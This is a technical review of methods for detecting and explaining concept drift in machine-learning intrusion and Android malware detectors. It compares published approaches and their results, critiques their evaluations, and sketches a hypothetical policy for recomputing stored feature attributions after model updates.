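An alarm that needs no labels can also help a team decide when to label new data. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) compares average feature importance between a reference batch and each new batch of 1,000 connections. It measures importance with SHAP or by shuffling a feature's values and counting how many predictions change. For each feature that ranks highly in either batch, it divides the change in importance by the larger of the two values, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 counts as 0.75. A statistical test then monitors the average of these changes. After an alarm, the detector learns from a few labelled batches, and the team then returns to working without labels.

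The only dataset with published results is NSL-KDD, a revision of a 1999 benchmark. Drago and colleagues arranged it so that unfamiliar traffic appeared partway through the stream and the original traffic later returned. The method detected both changes after a slight delay. The importance profile changed sharply when the unfamiliar traffic appeared and resembled the original again at the end, a pattern that random noise would be unlikely to produce.

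Their system needed labels for 5.4% of the data, while two standard adaptive detectors needed labels for all of it. However, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.3% for one type of detector and from 98.9% to 96.6% for the other, roughly tripling the error rate in both cases. The reduction in labelling would also be smaller on a stream with more frequent drift, because each alarm triggers another round of labelling. Another label-free alarm, which monitored the shape of the raw input distributions, also detected the drift. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that label-free alarms can reduce labelling than that they need explanations to do so.

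### Whether the boundary or the malware changed

After detecting a shift, a malware team still has to work out what kind of problem it has. *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines* (Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, 2025) distinguishes a misplaced decision boundary from a change in the malware or benign apps. For example, a detector trained on too few benign apps may have a misplaced boundary and later misclassify benign apps that have not changed.

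Their pipeline adds two classifiers to the main detector. One learns which malware the main detector detects and which it misses, and the other does the same for benign apps. The pipeline then monitors errors at three levels: overall, within each class, and in the two added classifiers. The combination of alarms across these levels suggests a cause of the drift.

| Alarms | Interpretation |
|---|---|
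| Added classifiers only | The apps have changed, but detection still works |
| Overall and class, but not added classifiers | The boundary is in the wrong place |
| All three levels | Changed apps are already causing errors |
| Overall only | False alarm |

In the first case, the pipeline also checks the main detector's confidence. A drop in confidence suggests that the changed apps are moving towards the decision boundary, so early retraining may prevent errors. Unchanged confidence suggests that they are moving in a harmless direction.

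Tripathi and colleagues ran this pipeline more than 5,000 times on the Drebin data and on AndroZoo, a larger Android collection. In one Drebin experiment, they attributed the initial drop in accuracy to a misplaced boundary and later drops to changed apps. They suspected that discarding benign apps to balance the classes had misplaced the boundary. When they kept twice as many benign apps as malicious ones, the pipeline detected fewer boundary problems, which is consistent with their suspicion.

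No run produced a combination of alarms that their theory rules out, and they also take this as confirmation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of the three levels can either raise an alarm or not, and their scheme has an interpretation for all eight possible combinations. Only the direction in which confidence moves could contradict the scheme.

Retraining in response to the alarm from the added classifiers gave the best average F1 at every class ratio on both datasets. In the published timing runs, however, this alarm led to 13 retrainings on Drebin and 19 on AndroZoo, compared with five on each for the ordinary alarm. The total running time was about 8.8 times as long on both. Some of the improvement may therefore come from retraining more often rather than at better moments. Retraining the same number of times at regular intervals would be a useful control.

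The pipeline also needs the true label of every app, unlike the Explanation Shift detector and E2D2. Tripathi and colleagues assume that labels arrive immediately and acknowledge that any delay would postpone the explanations equally. The pipeline does not identify which features changed, so an analyst still has to find out what the new malware does.

### Why one sample does not fit

Explaining why a sample is unfamiliar is a different task from explaining why a detector flagged it. Suppose a new malicious app sends text messages as older malware did but hides its code with a new packing tool. An explanation of the alert may attribute it almost entirely to the SEND_SMS permission. The packing tool distinguishes the app from earlier malware, but it may receive no attribution because the detector has never learned to use it for classification.

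CADE (Yang et al., 2021) looks for this second kind of explanation. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to place samples of the same class close together and samples of different classes far apart. A sample far from every known class counts as drifting, and CADE searches for the features that separate it from its nearest class. In the example, suppose known members of the nearest family lie within 3 units of its centre and the new app lies 10 units away. If giving the app the family's usual packing features reduces the distance to 2, while changing SEND_SMS leaves it at 10, the packing tool explains why the app does not fit.

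Such an explanation depends on which known class is nearest. An app from a completely new family may be almost equally far from two old ones, and a small change in the app or the trained network could then switch the comparison and the listed features. The explanation also describes distances in CADE's own network, so it need not be faithful to the detector that raised the alert. Tripathi and colleagues prefer explanations based on the decision boundary because these can also account for false drift alarms, whereas distance-based ones cover only real changes. On the other hand, a distance can identify the features of unfamiliar malware before it crosses any boundary. (DREAM, which the next section covers, also links explanations of drift to retraining.)

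### Samples that represent the shift

An analyst cannot read an explanation for each of thousands of new flows. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) explains a shift by selecting a small set of old and new samples, an approach adapted from OWAD, an earlier system for anomaly detectors. The detector compares each flow with an average representation of normal traffic and converts the similarity into a probability that the flow is normal. A statistical test then checks whether the distribution of these probabilities has changed.

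If it has, the method gives every old and new sample a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to meet three goals:

- the selected samples should reproduce the new distribution of probabilities;
- the selection should be as small as possible;
- each weight should end up close to 0 or 1, so that the method clearly keeps or rejects the sample.

Suppose all old flows had a probability of about 0.95 of being normal, while 70% of the new ones have 0.95 and 30% have 0.6. Combining seven old flows with three of the new flows at 0.6 reproduces the new distribution. The analyst can inspect the three new flows to see what has changed and the seven old ones to see what has stayed the same.

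The main weakness is that the selection uses only one number per flow. A file transfer to a new backup server and a slow port scan might both have a probability of 0.6. The method could then select three backup flows and no scans without doing any worse on its first goal. Comparing the features or their attributions as well would make this less likely, but would probably require a larger selection.

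Mousavipour and colleagues evaluate their labelling and detection but do not separately test whether the selected samples explain the shift. One of their two test settings, which uses attacks and benign traffic from 2017 as the old data and from 2019 as the new data, would also be a doubtful basis for such a test. The 2019 dataset had so little benign traffic that they artificially generated 1,245,236 of its 1,270,155 benign samples. An explanation of how benign traffic changed would therefore mostly describe artificial flows.

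### Maps from old data to new

*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) describes a shift as a map that moves the old data towards the new data. The simplest map adds the difference between the new and old averages to every sample. This map is easy to understand but can hide opposite changes in different groups.

For example, suppose half of a network's flows are web requests of 400 kilobytes and half are backups of 1,000 kilobytes. Later the requests shrink to 200 kilobytes and the backups grow to 1,400. The average flow size rises by 100 kilobytes, which matches neither group's change. A $k$-cluster map divides the data into $k$ groups and moves each by its own amount. With two groups, it moves the requests by −200 kilobytes and the backups by +400, which describes the change exactly.

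Kulinski and Inouye measure how well a map $T$ describes a shift from the old distribution $P$ to the new distribution $Q$ with a score they call PercentExplained:

$$\text{PE} = 1 - \frac{W_2^2(T(P),Q)}{W_2^2(P,Q)}$$

Here $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance that the samples of one distribution must move to match the other. In the example, the original value is $(200^2 + 400^2)/2 = 100{,}000$. Adding 100 kilobytes to every flow still leaves each one 300 kilobytes from its target, so the value falls to $300^2 = 90{,}000$. The simple map therefore explains only 10% of the shift, while the two-group map explains 100%.

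A $k$-sparse map instead limits the number of features that change. It selects the $k$ features whose averages differ most and moves the samples only along these. An analyst can choose a small $k$ for a short explanation or a larger $k$ for a more complete one. But if only the correlations between features change, as in the invented four-feature detector, the averages stay the same and can't be used to choose which features to select.

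The experiments used census records, internet comments and medical images. In the census data, a four-group map from men to women showed that the income gap was largest among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree. In this group, nearly 100% of men and 38% of women had a high income, a difference that comparing overall averages hides. The comments are closer to malware data, because they are represented by the presence or absence of about 30,000 words, much like Drebin's strings. A simple map with ten words explained 2.8% of the shift between comments about men and comments about women, and a more flexible one explained 16.8%. A short list of app features might likewise explain only a small part of a shift in Android malware.

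These maps do not use the detector, so they can highlight changes that have no effect on it. They also assume that the data moved as little as possible. If ransomware replaces text-message fraud, a map may pair the two as if one had turned into the other. Kulinski and Inouye warn against such causal readings and also warn that feature scaling affects the result. Scaling matters for traffic data because byte counts can be in the millions while flags are 0 or 1.

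A map can also make impossible changes. Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, found that a map from people with low incomes to people with high incomes changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low-income people. Such a change is useless to anyone designing a policy. Such explanations can also be fragile. In another example, a small alteration to the old data added 11.7 percentage points to the share of people whose recorded sex the map changed.

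Their correction divides both datasets into the same groups, computes PercentExplained within each group, and chooses the map that maximises the lowest of these values. In the income example, this raised PercentExplained for women from 73.6% to 81.8% while lowering the overall value only from 87% to 86.6%. The corrected map preserved the groups and changed age and education instead.

Grouping network flows by protocol could discourage a map from turning TCP flows into UDP flows, and would need no labels. Grouping by attack type would be more useful to an analyst but would require labels for the new data. Stein and colleagues tested neither option. Their method encourages sensible changes but does not guarantee them, because it rewards a good fit within each group without forbidding moves between groups.

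### Comparing rules for malware families

Analysts who know which family their samples belong to can compare descriptions of that family over time. Chow and colleagues did this with the weights of linear models. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) uses human-readable rules instead. The RIPPER algorithm learns rules, such as "the first feature is at least 48 and the third is 72", that separate a family's samples from benign programs. Running it separately on older and newer samples gives two sets of rules to compare.

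The distance between two rule sets is the share of samples on which they disagree. If the old and new rules give different answers for three out of ten programs, the distance is 0.3. Because the distance depends only on the rules' answers, two sets that use completely different features have a distance of zero if they select the same programs, which can easily happen when features are redundant.

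To control for noise, Jurečková and Jureček split each original family at random into two halves, learned rules from each half and measured the distance between them. For Mokes, a Windows backdoor, this distance was up to 15 times smaller than the distance between the original and changed samples. The gap between the two distances was smallest for Makoob, a spyware family, among the six families. The method reports drift if a new distance exceeds the midpoint between the average distance within the original family and the average distance to the changed samples.

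Overall accuracy was 92.08%, with 38 errors in 480 tests across six families and eight feature-set sizes. Agensla and Mokes had no errors, while DCRat had 18 in 80 tests. These figures are hard to interpret because setting the threshold requires samples of the changed family, which a team would not have before the change. Jurečková and Jureček also do not report how many tests contained no drift, so the accuracy of a method that always reports drift is unknown.

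The changed samples also came from an automated tool rather than from later versions of the malware. The tool edited the original files, for example by adding data or renaming sections, until a detector classified them as benign. The rules use features of the file's structure, so they may have detected the tool's edits. Malware authors make such edits too, but they also add functions and change targets, and the experiment contains no examples of those changes.

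Readable rules should make it easy to see what changed, but the only published example describes Agensla at one point in time and calls its features $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. Rule sets from before and after a real change, with meaningful feature names, would demonstrate this better. The analyst would also need to compare rules from two halves of the original family's samples, since a condition that appears in only one half may be due to chance.

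## Renewing explanations after drift or a model update

A detector's explanations can become outdated even if it stays in the same network or app store. Suppose an analyst opens a malware alert from March, but the developer retrained the detector in April. The attributions stored with the alert describe the retired model that raised it, while recomputed attributions would describe its replacement. Which set is right depends on what the analyst wants to know.

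### What each choice can answer

In the invented Android detector, retraining lowers the weight of code loading from 2 to 1 and raises the weight of text messages from 1 to 2. The background can also change, from older apps to recent ones. The table shows the attributions an analyst would see for the same app under each choice, with code loading first.

| Choice | Attributions | Question answered |
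|---|---|---|
| Keep the old explanation | 1.8, 0.5 | Why did the detector raise this alert at the time? |
| Recompute with the old background | 0.9, 1.0 | What did the update change for this app? |
| Recompute with a new background | 0.2, 1.8 | What makes this app stand out from current apps, according to the current model? |
| Recompute only where the model has changed | Old or new values | The same as for full recomputation, at a lower cost and with some risk of missing a change |

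Auditing a past decision requires the old model and the old background data. If a bank blocked a payment in March and the customer complains in June, attributions from the June model may list reasons that played no part in the decision. To reproduce the original explanation, the bank has to keep the payment's exact feature values, the model file, the background rows, the explainer's version and settings and, for KernelSHAP, the random seed. The original attributions take little storage, so the bank should keep them too and never overwrite them.

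The customer may also want to know what would count against the same payment today. Answering that requires the current model, and old explanations are a poor substitute for fresh ones. In Ozechi's fraud study, the top five features from the old explanations had only 0.72 to 0.77 times as much effect on the updated detectors as the top five from fresh explanations.

### Finding stored attributions that are out of date

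Some detectors learn from every new batch of data, so recomputing all stored attributions after each update would take too long. Haug and colleagues designed CDLEEDS, their 2022 method for data streams, to find the regions of the data where recomputation is necessary. Because attributions such as SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a baseline, a change in this difference means at least one attribution has changed. CDLEEDS can therefore detect outdated attributions without computing any.

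Checking every old input after every update would still require many predictions, and a single comparison could be noisy. CDLEEDS instead monitors groups of similar inputs:

1. For each new observation, it computes the model's output and subtracts the baseline. The baseline is the model's output for a moving average of the inputs, in which each new input has a weight of 0.001.
2. It passes the observation down a binary tree of clusters to the most similar leaf. Each leaf keeps up to 200 recent observations with their differences from the baseline.
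3. If a leaf contains an observation that is too unlike the leaf's average, CDLEEDS splits the leaf. The two most dissimilar observations become the centres of the new leaves.
4. Otherwise, it compares the older half of the leaf's differences with the newer half, using a t-test at the 1% level. A significant result means that attributions for inputs near this leaf are probably out of date.
5. If a branch has received no observations for a while, CDLEEDS removes it, so that the tree follows the data.

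Suppose one leaf holds 200 similar web requests. The older 100 score 0.10 above the baseline on average, and the newer 100 score 0.35 above it. Another leaf holds backups, which score 0.05 above the baseline in both the older and newer halves. If both of the first leaf's differences from the baseline are reliable, the team should recompute the attributions of stored web requests and can keep those of the backups.

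Haug and colleagues tested how much work this saves on a logistic regression that kept learning. They computed SHAP values for 100 random observations from each of four datasets, and recomputed an observation's values only if it moved to a new leaf or CDLEEDS detected a change nearby. The table compares this with recomputing at every time step.

| Dataset | Recalculations avoided | Average deviation from the true SHAP values |
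|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 80.05% | 0.10 ± 0.15 |
| Bank-Marketing | 95.71% | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| TüEyeQ (an IQ test) | 95.97% | 0.45 ± 0.29 |
| Electricity | 56.11% | 0.11 ± 0.11 |

Haug and colleagues call the deviations negligible because some attributions were as large as 17.5 on Adult and −24 on Electricity. But a deviation of 0.10 could matter for an observation whose attributions are all below 1 in magnitude. They also don't compare their method with recalculating on a fixed schedule. Recalculating at every fifth time step would also avoid 80% of the recalculations, and doing so at every twenty-fifth would avoid 96%. Without the deviations for such a schedule, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from detecting changes and how much from the attributions changing slowly.

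The method also misses changes in attributions that leave their sum the same. If each feature of the Android detector appeared in 30% of background apps, retraining would change the example app's attributions from 1.4 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 1.4. The sum is 2.1 both times, so CDLEEDS would detect no change even though the ranking has reversed. Such swaps are likely in security data because so many features are redundant.

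CDLEEDS's definition of similarity may also need adjusting for malware. It measures similarity with a radial basis function, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and it counts inputs as neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95. If the function divides the squared distance by the number of features, as common software does by default, two apps with LAMDA's 4,561 yes-or-no features can differ in 233 of them and still be neighbours. Two apps with 100 of these features each and none in common would therefore be neighbours.

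Haug and colleagues tested whether CDLEEDS could also detect drift in the whole stream. The only security dataset in the study was KDD Cup 1999, an old intrusion benchmark, in which they created drift by shuffling the values of informative features. On this dataset, CDLEEDS took 5,412 observations to detect a change, compared with 550 for ECDD and 20,177 for ADWIN, which both monitor the error rate and so need labels. Over all 11 datasets, the average of recall and precision was 0.58 for CDLEEDS and 0.56 for each of the other two. These scores are modest, because a method that raises an alarm at every observation has a recall of 1 and therefore scores at least 0.5.

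More recent work on security streams has often used attributions to detect drift. E2D2 and the framework of Drago and colleagues, both from 2026, compute attributions or feature importance for new data and look for changes in them. CDLEEDS, by contrast, monitors the model's outputs to decide which attributions to compute. A team could combine the two approaches, but it would still have to check for changes that leave the sum of the attributions the same.

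### Comparing attributions before and after an update

Before releasing a retrained detector, a developer may also want to know whether it has learned anything useful from the update. In *Understanding Update of Machine-Learning-Based Malware Detection by Clustering Changes in Feature Attributions*, Fan, Shibahara and colleagues (2021) computed feature attributions for the same Android apps under the old and new models, then grouped the apps whose attributions had changed in similar ways.

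For a feature with SHAP value $v_1$ under the old model and $v_2$ under the new one, they define a rate of increase:

$$I = \frac{v_2 - v_1 \pm 0.01}{\min(|v_1|, |v_2|) + 0.01}$$

The sign in the numerator is plus if the value rises and minus if it falls. A rise from 0 to 0.05 gives a rate of 6, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 gives only 0.29. The measure is designed to find features that the model has started or stopped using. It is less suited to reversals, since a change from 0.20 to −0.20 gives a rate of about −2, which is smaller in magnitude than the 6 for a minor feature that has just appeared.

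For each app, Fan and colleagues kept the features whose rate exceeded a threshold in either direction. They measured the Jaccard similarity between these feature sets and grouped the apps with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, treating two apps as neighbours if their similarity was at least 0.5. They then selected the clusters whose average prediction had changed and listed up to ten features for each.

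They tested this on random forests with Drebin features, trained on a year of apps from between 2016 and 2018. Each update removed the oldest six months of apps and added the next six. To produce both good and bad updates deliberately, they selected the new apps in four ways: an equal number from every month, apps from the latest month only, malware from three major families only, or malware that more than 20 antivirus engines had flagged. The table's AUC values are averages over three updates, and the last two columns give the results of each update separately.

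| New data | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on later apps | Clusters | Net predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.961 | 0.940 | 5, 1, 5 | 103, 70, 78 |
| Latest month | 0.965 | 0.949 | 4, 6, 6 | 122, 104, 131 |
| Three families | 0.975 | 0.920 | 3, 3, 2 | 31, −17, −27 |
| Easily detected malware | 0.975 | 0.907 | 3, 0, 1 | 25, 0, 12 |

Adding only easily detected malware barely improved on the old models, which averaged 0.906 on the later apps. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of its own training data, gave the two worst kinds of update the highest scores, so a developer who relied on it would have released the wrong models. These scores were probably high because a narrow selection of malware is easier to recognise.

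Fan and colleagues look for three warning signs in the clusters. Few clusters suggest that the model has learned only a few families. Clusters whose predictions have become wrong suggest that it has forgotten some families, and a small net number of corrected predictions suggests that the update was ineffective. Only the three-family updates produced clusters with newly wrong predictions, one in the second update and two in the third. In one such cluster, features with the prefixes com.qihoo.util and blue.sky.vn had lost all their attribution. These prefixes can help a developer decide which malware to add to the training data.

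The number of clusters is a less convincing sign. The second update with apps from every month produced a single cluster, which Fan and colleagues count as a warning, yet it raised the AUC on later apps from 0.893 to 0.927. They also analysed each update on its own training data, and malware from only three families would probably produce few clusters whatever the model had learned. A developer could discover such a narrow selection by counting families. Explaining the same held-out apps with every version would separate the effect of the model from that of the data. The net number of corrected predictions matched later performance fairly well, but it is computed from labels and two sets of predictions, without using attributions.

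The attributions also show which features are behind a change. One cluster consisted mainly of functions for near-field communication, which ranked between 81st and 109th by SHAP value, so a developer reading an ordinary ranking would probably have missed them. Another consisted of video-player functions. These features describe the update, but an analyst would still have to find out whether they are related to an attack. (The study mentions 36 updates, although four kinds of data and three periods make 12.) Fan and colleagues did not test the method with developers and leave a user study to future work.

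### DREAM: correcting explanations as well as labels

The methods described so far use an analyst's knowledge only to label apps, if at all. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) also lets the analyst correct the explanation, and uses the correction to update the model. It works with classifiers that assign Android malware to families, and mainly addresses malware from families that were not in the training data.

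DREAM's drift detector is an autoencoder that compresses each app into a short list of numbers. Some of the numbers represent concepts, meaning behaviours that an analyst would recognise, such as stealing private information, remote control or demanding a ransom. The others hold whatever else is needed to reconstruct the app and separate the families. Training has four goals:

- the reconstruction should resemble the original app;
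- apps from the same family should be close together, and apps from different families far apart;
- the concept values should match the known behaviours, ignoring any behaviour whose label is missing;
- the family classifier should give similar outputs for the app and its reconstruction.

The last goal connects the detector to the classifier and also supplies the drift score. If $M(x)_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to family $y$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of app $x$, the score is

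$$u(x) = -\log \max_y M(x)_y \;-\; \lambda \sum_y M(x)_y \log M(\hat{x})_y$$

The first term is large if the classifier is unsure about the app. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is large if the classifier is unsure or gives the reconstruction different probabilities. Suppose there are two families, the classifier gives an app probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 1$. If the classifier gives the reconstruction the same probabilities, the score is 0.43. If it gives the reconstruction 0.3 and 0.7, the score rises to 1.22, because the concepts the autoencoder has learned do not preserve what the classifier relied on. Computing the score does not require the training data, which helps when a detector runs on a customer's machine.

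He et al. left out one of eight families at a time and tested whether the score could identify apps from the omitted family. DREAM's AUC was 12.0% higher than *CADE*'s on average across two datasets and three classifiers. CADE measures an app's distance from the known families without using the classifier. But with Drebin features, the two methods performed about equally well.

DREAM explains why an app is drifting by searching for a small set of concepts to replace. It takes a typical app of the predicted family and copies some of its concept values into the drifting app's list. The search favours replacements that bring the drifting app closer to the family's centre and lower its drift score. If replacing the values for remote control and ransom is enough, these two concepts explain the drift.

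An analyst can then correct both the family and the behaviours. For example, the analyst might relabel an app as GhostCtrl and mark it as stealing private information, sending messages or making calls, allowing remote control and demanding a ransom. DREAM updates the classifier's parameters $\Theta$ and the detector's parameters $\Psi$ together:

$$\min_{\Theta,\Psi}\; L_{\text{family}}(\Theta) + L_{\text{detector}}(\Psi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{reliability}}(\Theta,\Psi)$$

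$L_{\text{family}}$ uses the corrected family, and $L_{\text{detector}}$ uses the corrected behaviours. The reliability term penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an app and for its reconstruction. Correcting a behaviour changes how the detector reconstructs the app, which also changes the classifier through the reliability term. Ordinary retraining uses only the corrected family.

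The table shows the classifier's F1 scores with Drebin features after each kind of update. Malradar is a newer collection, from 2015 to 2021.

| Apps labelled | Drebin data, ordinary retraining | Drebin data, DREAM | Malradar, ordinary retraining | Malradar, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.805 | 0.191 | 0.469 |
| 20 | 0.528 | 0.928 | 0.291 | 0.921 |
| 40 | 0.886 | 0.956 | 0.631 | 0.967 |
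| 100 | 0.923 | 0.975 | 0.904 | 0.982 |

DREAM's advantage is largest with few labels, when analysts' time matters most, but it was much smaller for some other classifiers. For one based on sequences of API calls, DREAM reached an F1 of 0.766 with 40 labels from Malradar, compared with 0.756 for ordinary retraining.

An F1 of 0.173 is surprisingly low for a classifier already trained on seven of the eight families. Both updates began by replacing the output layer with a random one, so part of the difference may come from how quickly each method retrained this layer. The updates also differ in both training procedure and feedback. Running the joint update with corrected families but uncorrected behaviours would show how much the corrected explanations contribute.

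The experiments simulated the analysts' corrections by giving every app in a family the same behaviour labels, which for Malradar came from threat reports. This is a realistic way to save effort, but it does not test whether analysts can understand and correct the explanation of an individual app.

### What the 97.2% gain measures

He and colleagues evaluate their explanations mainly with the Cross Boundary P-value (CBP). They replace the concepts or features an explanation selected and recompute the app's drift score. CBP is the share of training apps in the predicted family whose drift score is at least as high as the altered app's. A typical training app would have a CBP of about 0.5, and an altered app that still looks unfamiliar has a CBP near 0.

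The 2024 version of *DREAM* reports the following averages on the Drebin data. The baseline uses Integrated Gradients to attribute the drift score. For concepts, He and colleagues adapted CADE's explainer to use DREAM's detector.

| Explainer | CBP for concepts | CBP for input features |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.228 |
| CADE | 0.351 | 0.173 |
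| DREAM | 0.391 | 0.331 |

DREAM's CBP is 97.2% higher than that of Integrated Gradients for concepts and 45.2% higher for input features. He and colleagues take this difference as evidence that their design is especially effective in concept space. A comparison with random selection suggests a less favourable reading, because DREAM's gain over random is smaller for concepts (0.247) than for features (0.314). The percentage is higher for concepts largely because Integrated Gradients does poorly there, scoring only 0.054 above random. DREAM's gain over the adapted CADE explainer for concepts is a smaller 11.5%, although DREAM was ahead for all eight left-out families.

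The metric also favours DREAM by design, because CBP depends on DREAM's drift score and DREAM's explainer aims partly to lower that score. CADE's explainer minimises distance instead. On input features, it reduced the distance to the reference app by 97.4%, the same as DREAM, compared with 35.5% for Integrated Gradients. *CADE* presents explaining distances as much more effective than explaining decision boundaries, and its explainer does better than Integrated Gradients on distance but worse on CBP.

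CBP is best understood as a fidelity test for explanations of DREAM's drift detector. A high value means the selected concepts account for much of the drift score. It does not show that they explain the classifier's choice of family or that the malware behaves as they describe. Comparing the concepts with behaviours an analyst has confirmed in each app would test whether they describe the malware's behaviour correctly.

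### A worked regeneration policy

A hypothetical example shows how a policy for renewing explanations could work. A security team uses a random forest to detect Android malware and gets a new version of the model every month. It stores 100,000 explained alerts, of which 2,000 are still open. It stores each explanation with the app's features, the model's output, and the versions of the model, background data and explainer. New explanations appear beside the old ones instead of replacing them.

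Four events trigger action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| New model version | Recompute open alerts and check closed ones for changes |
| New background data | Recompute open alerts and keep closed ones as they are |
| Drift alarm, same model | Run the fidelity check on new alerts and decide whether to refresh the background |
| New explainer or feature extraction | Treat it as a new model version |

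A partial update also counts as a new version. *Concept Drift Adaptation Using Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning In Android Malware Detection* (2026) proposes freezing the part of a detector that turns apps into an internal representation and updating only a small adapter and the final classification layer. This leaves less of the detector to retrain, but the attributions of the original app features can still change because they also depend on the updated parts.

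When a new model arrives, the team first explains both versions' predictions on the same recent, labelled apps, which it holds out of training, and clusters the changes in the explanations, as Fan and colleagues did. As a control, it repeats the comparison with a copy of the old model trained on the old data with another seed. If that copy produces just as many clusters, the team can infer little about the new data from the clusters.

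The team then recomputes the attributions for open alerts with the new model, using both the old and the new background so that analysts can see whether the change of model or of background matters. For closed alerts, which analysts search for similar cases, the team first computes only the new output and base value. It recomputes the attributions if the difference between output and base value has changed by more than 0.05 since the old model. This check applies the basic idea of CDLEEDS directly to each alert, with the same background for both model versions.

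Because the sum can hide changes, the team also recomputes the explanations for 200 random alerts that passed this check. It counts an explanation as changed if its top five features differ by more than they do between seeds. If none of the 200 has changed, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the explanations it did not recompute have changed. If more than four have changed, it recomputes them all.

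For the fidelity check, the team takes 200 of the new explanations. In each, it finds the top features that together hold half of the total absolute attribution, replaces them with background values and measures the drop in the detector's score. It repeats this with 20 random feature sets of the same size, then divides the average drop for the top features by the average drop for the random sets. If this ratio is more than 10% below the previous version's ratio on the same apps, the team withholds the new attributions until the developer has found the cause. The 10% threshold is a choice, and the team should adjust it once it knows how much the ratio varies between seeds.

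Tolay's timings for a random forest, about 0.14 seconds per explanation, give a rough idea of the computing time needed. The table assumes that 12% of closed alerts fail the check.

| Task | Explanations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Open alerts, two backgrounds | 4,000 | 9 minutes |
| Closed alerts that fail the check | 11,760 | 27 minutes |
| Random sample | 200 | 28 seconds |
| All alerts, one background | 100,000 | 3.9 hours |

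The selective policy takes about 37 minutes, plus the time for predictions. The fidelity check needs 420,000 predictions if it uses 100 background rows. The actual times could be longer because TreeSHAP slows down as the number of explicit background rows grows.

Running CDLEEDS continuously would make less sense for this team, because its main benefit is for models that change after every observation. It also took 2.32 milliseconds per observation in Haug and colleagues' experiments, which would come to about 39 minutes for a million apps. A team with an XGBoost detector might need neither CDLEEDS nor the selective check, because recomputing all 100,000 explanations would take about 30 seconds at Tolay's speed for XGBoost.

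## Domain adaptation and the transfer of explanations

A team that adapts a detector to another network usually has only unlabelled traffic and perhaps a few labelled samples. Adaptation methods change how the detector computes its score from raw features, so they can change attributions even if the final classifier keeps its weights.

### Ways to adapt a detector

The simplest method rescales the features. Many detectors standardise their inputs by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On a new network, the team can replace the source network's mean and standard deviation with values from target traffic. This corrects for a network that is busier overall, but not for one where the features relate to attacks differently.

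Feature alignment goes further and maps both domains into a shared set of new features, in which source and target samples resemble each other. One way to learn the map is adversarial training. An encoder turns each sample into shared features, a label classifier uses them to recognise attacks, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which domain the sample came from. The encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{label}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

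where the two terms are the classifiers' losses and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This favours features that help to recognise attacks but do not reveal their domain. *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018) used adversarial alignment to move an object detector between two sets of street scenes. The overlap between proposed and true object locations rose from 18.8% to 28.5%, and to 30.3% with a term that kept two domain classifiers consistent.

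Matching the source and target feature distributions can do harm if the share of attacks differs between the domains. Suppose attacks make up 10% of source flows and 50% of target flows. If the shared features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses only those features flags the same share of flows in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore flags 10% of target flows and misses at least four fifths of the target attacks.

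Fine-tuning continues training a model on samples from the target domain. It normally needs labels, and the industrial detectors of Hakim and colleagues recovered very unevenly when fine-tuned with them. Mousavipour and colleagues avoid manual labels by using the model to label new flows. Their autoencoder produces two labels per flow, one from its encoder and one from its decoder, and the method keeps the one from the half that better separates normal from abnormal training data. A new copy of the model then trains on these labels, with a penalty that keeps pairs of flows similar if they were similar in the old model. F1 was up to 11.72% higher than for the earlier system OWAD. Attributions can still change, because the penalty preserves the similarities between flows but not the features behind them.

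### A gas pipeline and a water tank

Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, aligns traffic from a gas control system with traffic from a water storage tank. The method allows for domains with different features and needs no target labels:

1. Standardise each domain's features with that domain's own means and deviations.
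2. Reduce both domains to the same number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which combines the original features into a few new ones that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. Group each domain's samples with K-Medoids. This clustering method uses an actual sample as the centre of each cluster, so outliers affect it less than they affect an average.
4. Match each target cluster to the source cluster with the most similar centre. The similarity of two centres is $\exp(-d^2/\tau)$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $\tau$ is a scaling constant.
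5. Pair samples within matched clusters and learn a projection $A$ into a shared space.
6. Train a classifier on the projected source samples and apply it to the projected target samples.

The projection in step 5 minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} \lVert h^s_i - h^t_j\rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert A\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on the source, $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and $h^s_i$ and $h^t_j$ are the projected source and target samples. The middle term pulls paired samples together, and the last term keeps the projection from growing too large.

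Each of the four tests changed both the system and the type of attack. In one, the detector was trained on denial-of-service (DoS) attacks on the gas system and tested on another type, coded NMRI, on the water system. Wang compared the method with five ordinary classifiers, and the table gives the best result among the five for each score.

| Training data → test data | Accuracy, Wang | Accuracy, best other | F1, Wang | F1, best other |
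|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS, gas → NMRI, water | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| SMRI, gas → MPCI, water | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
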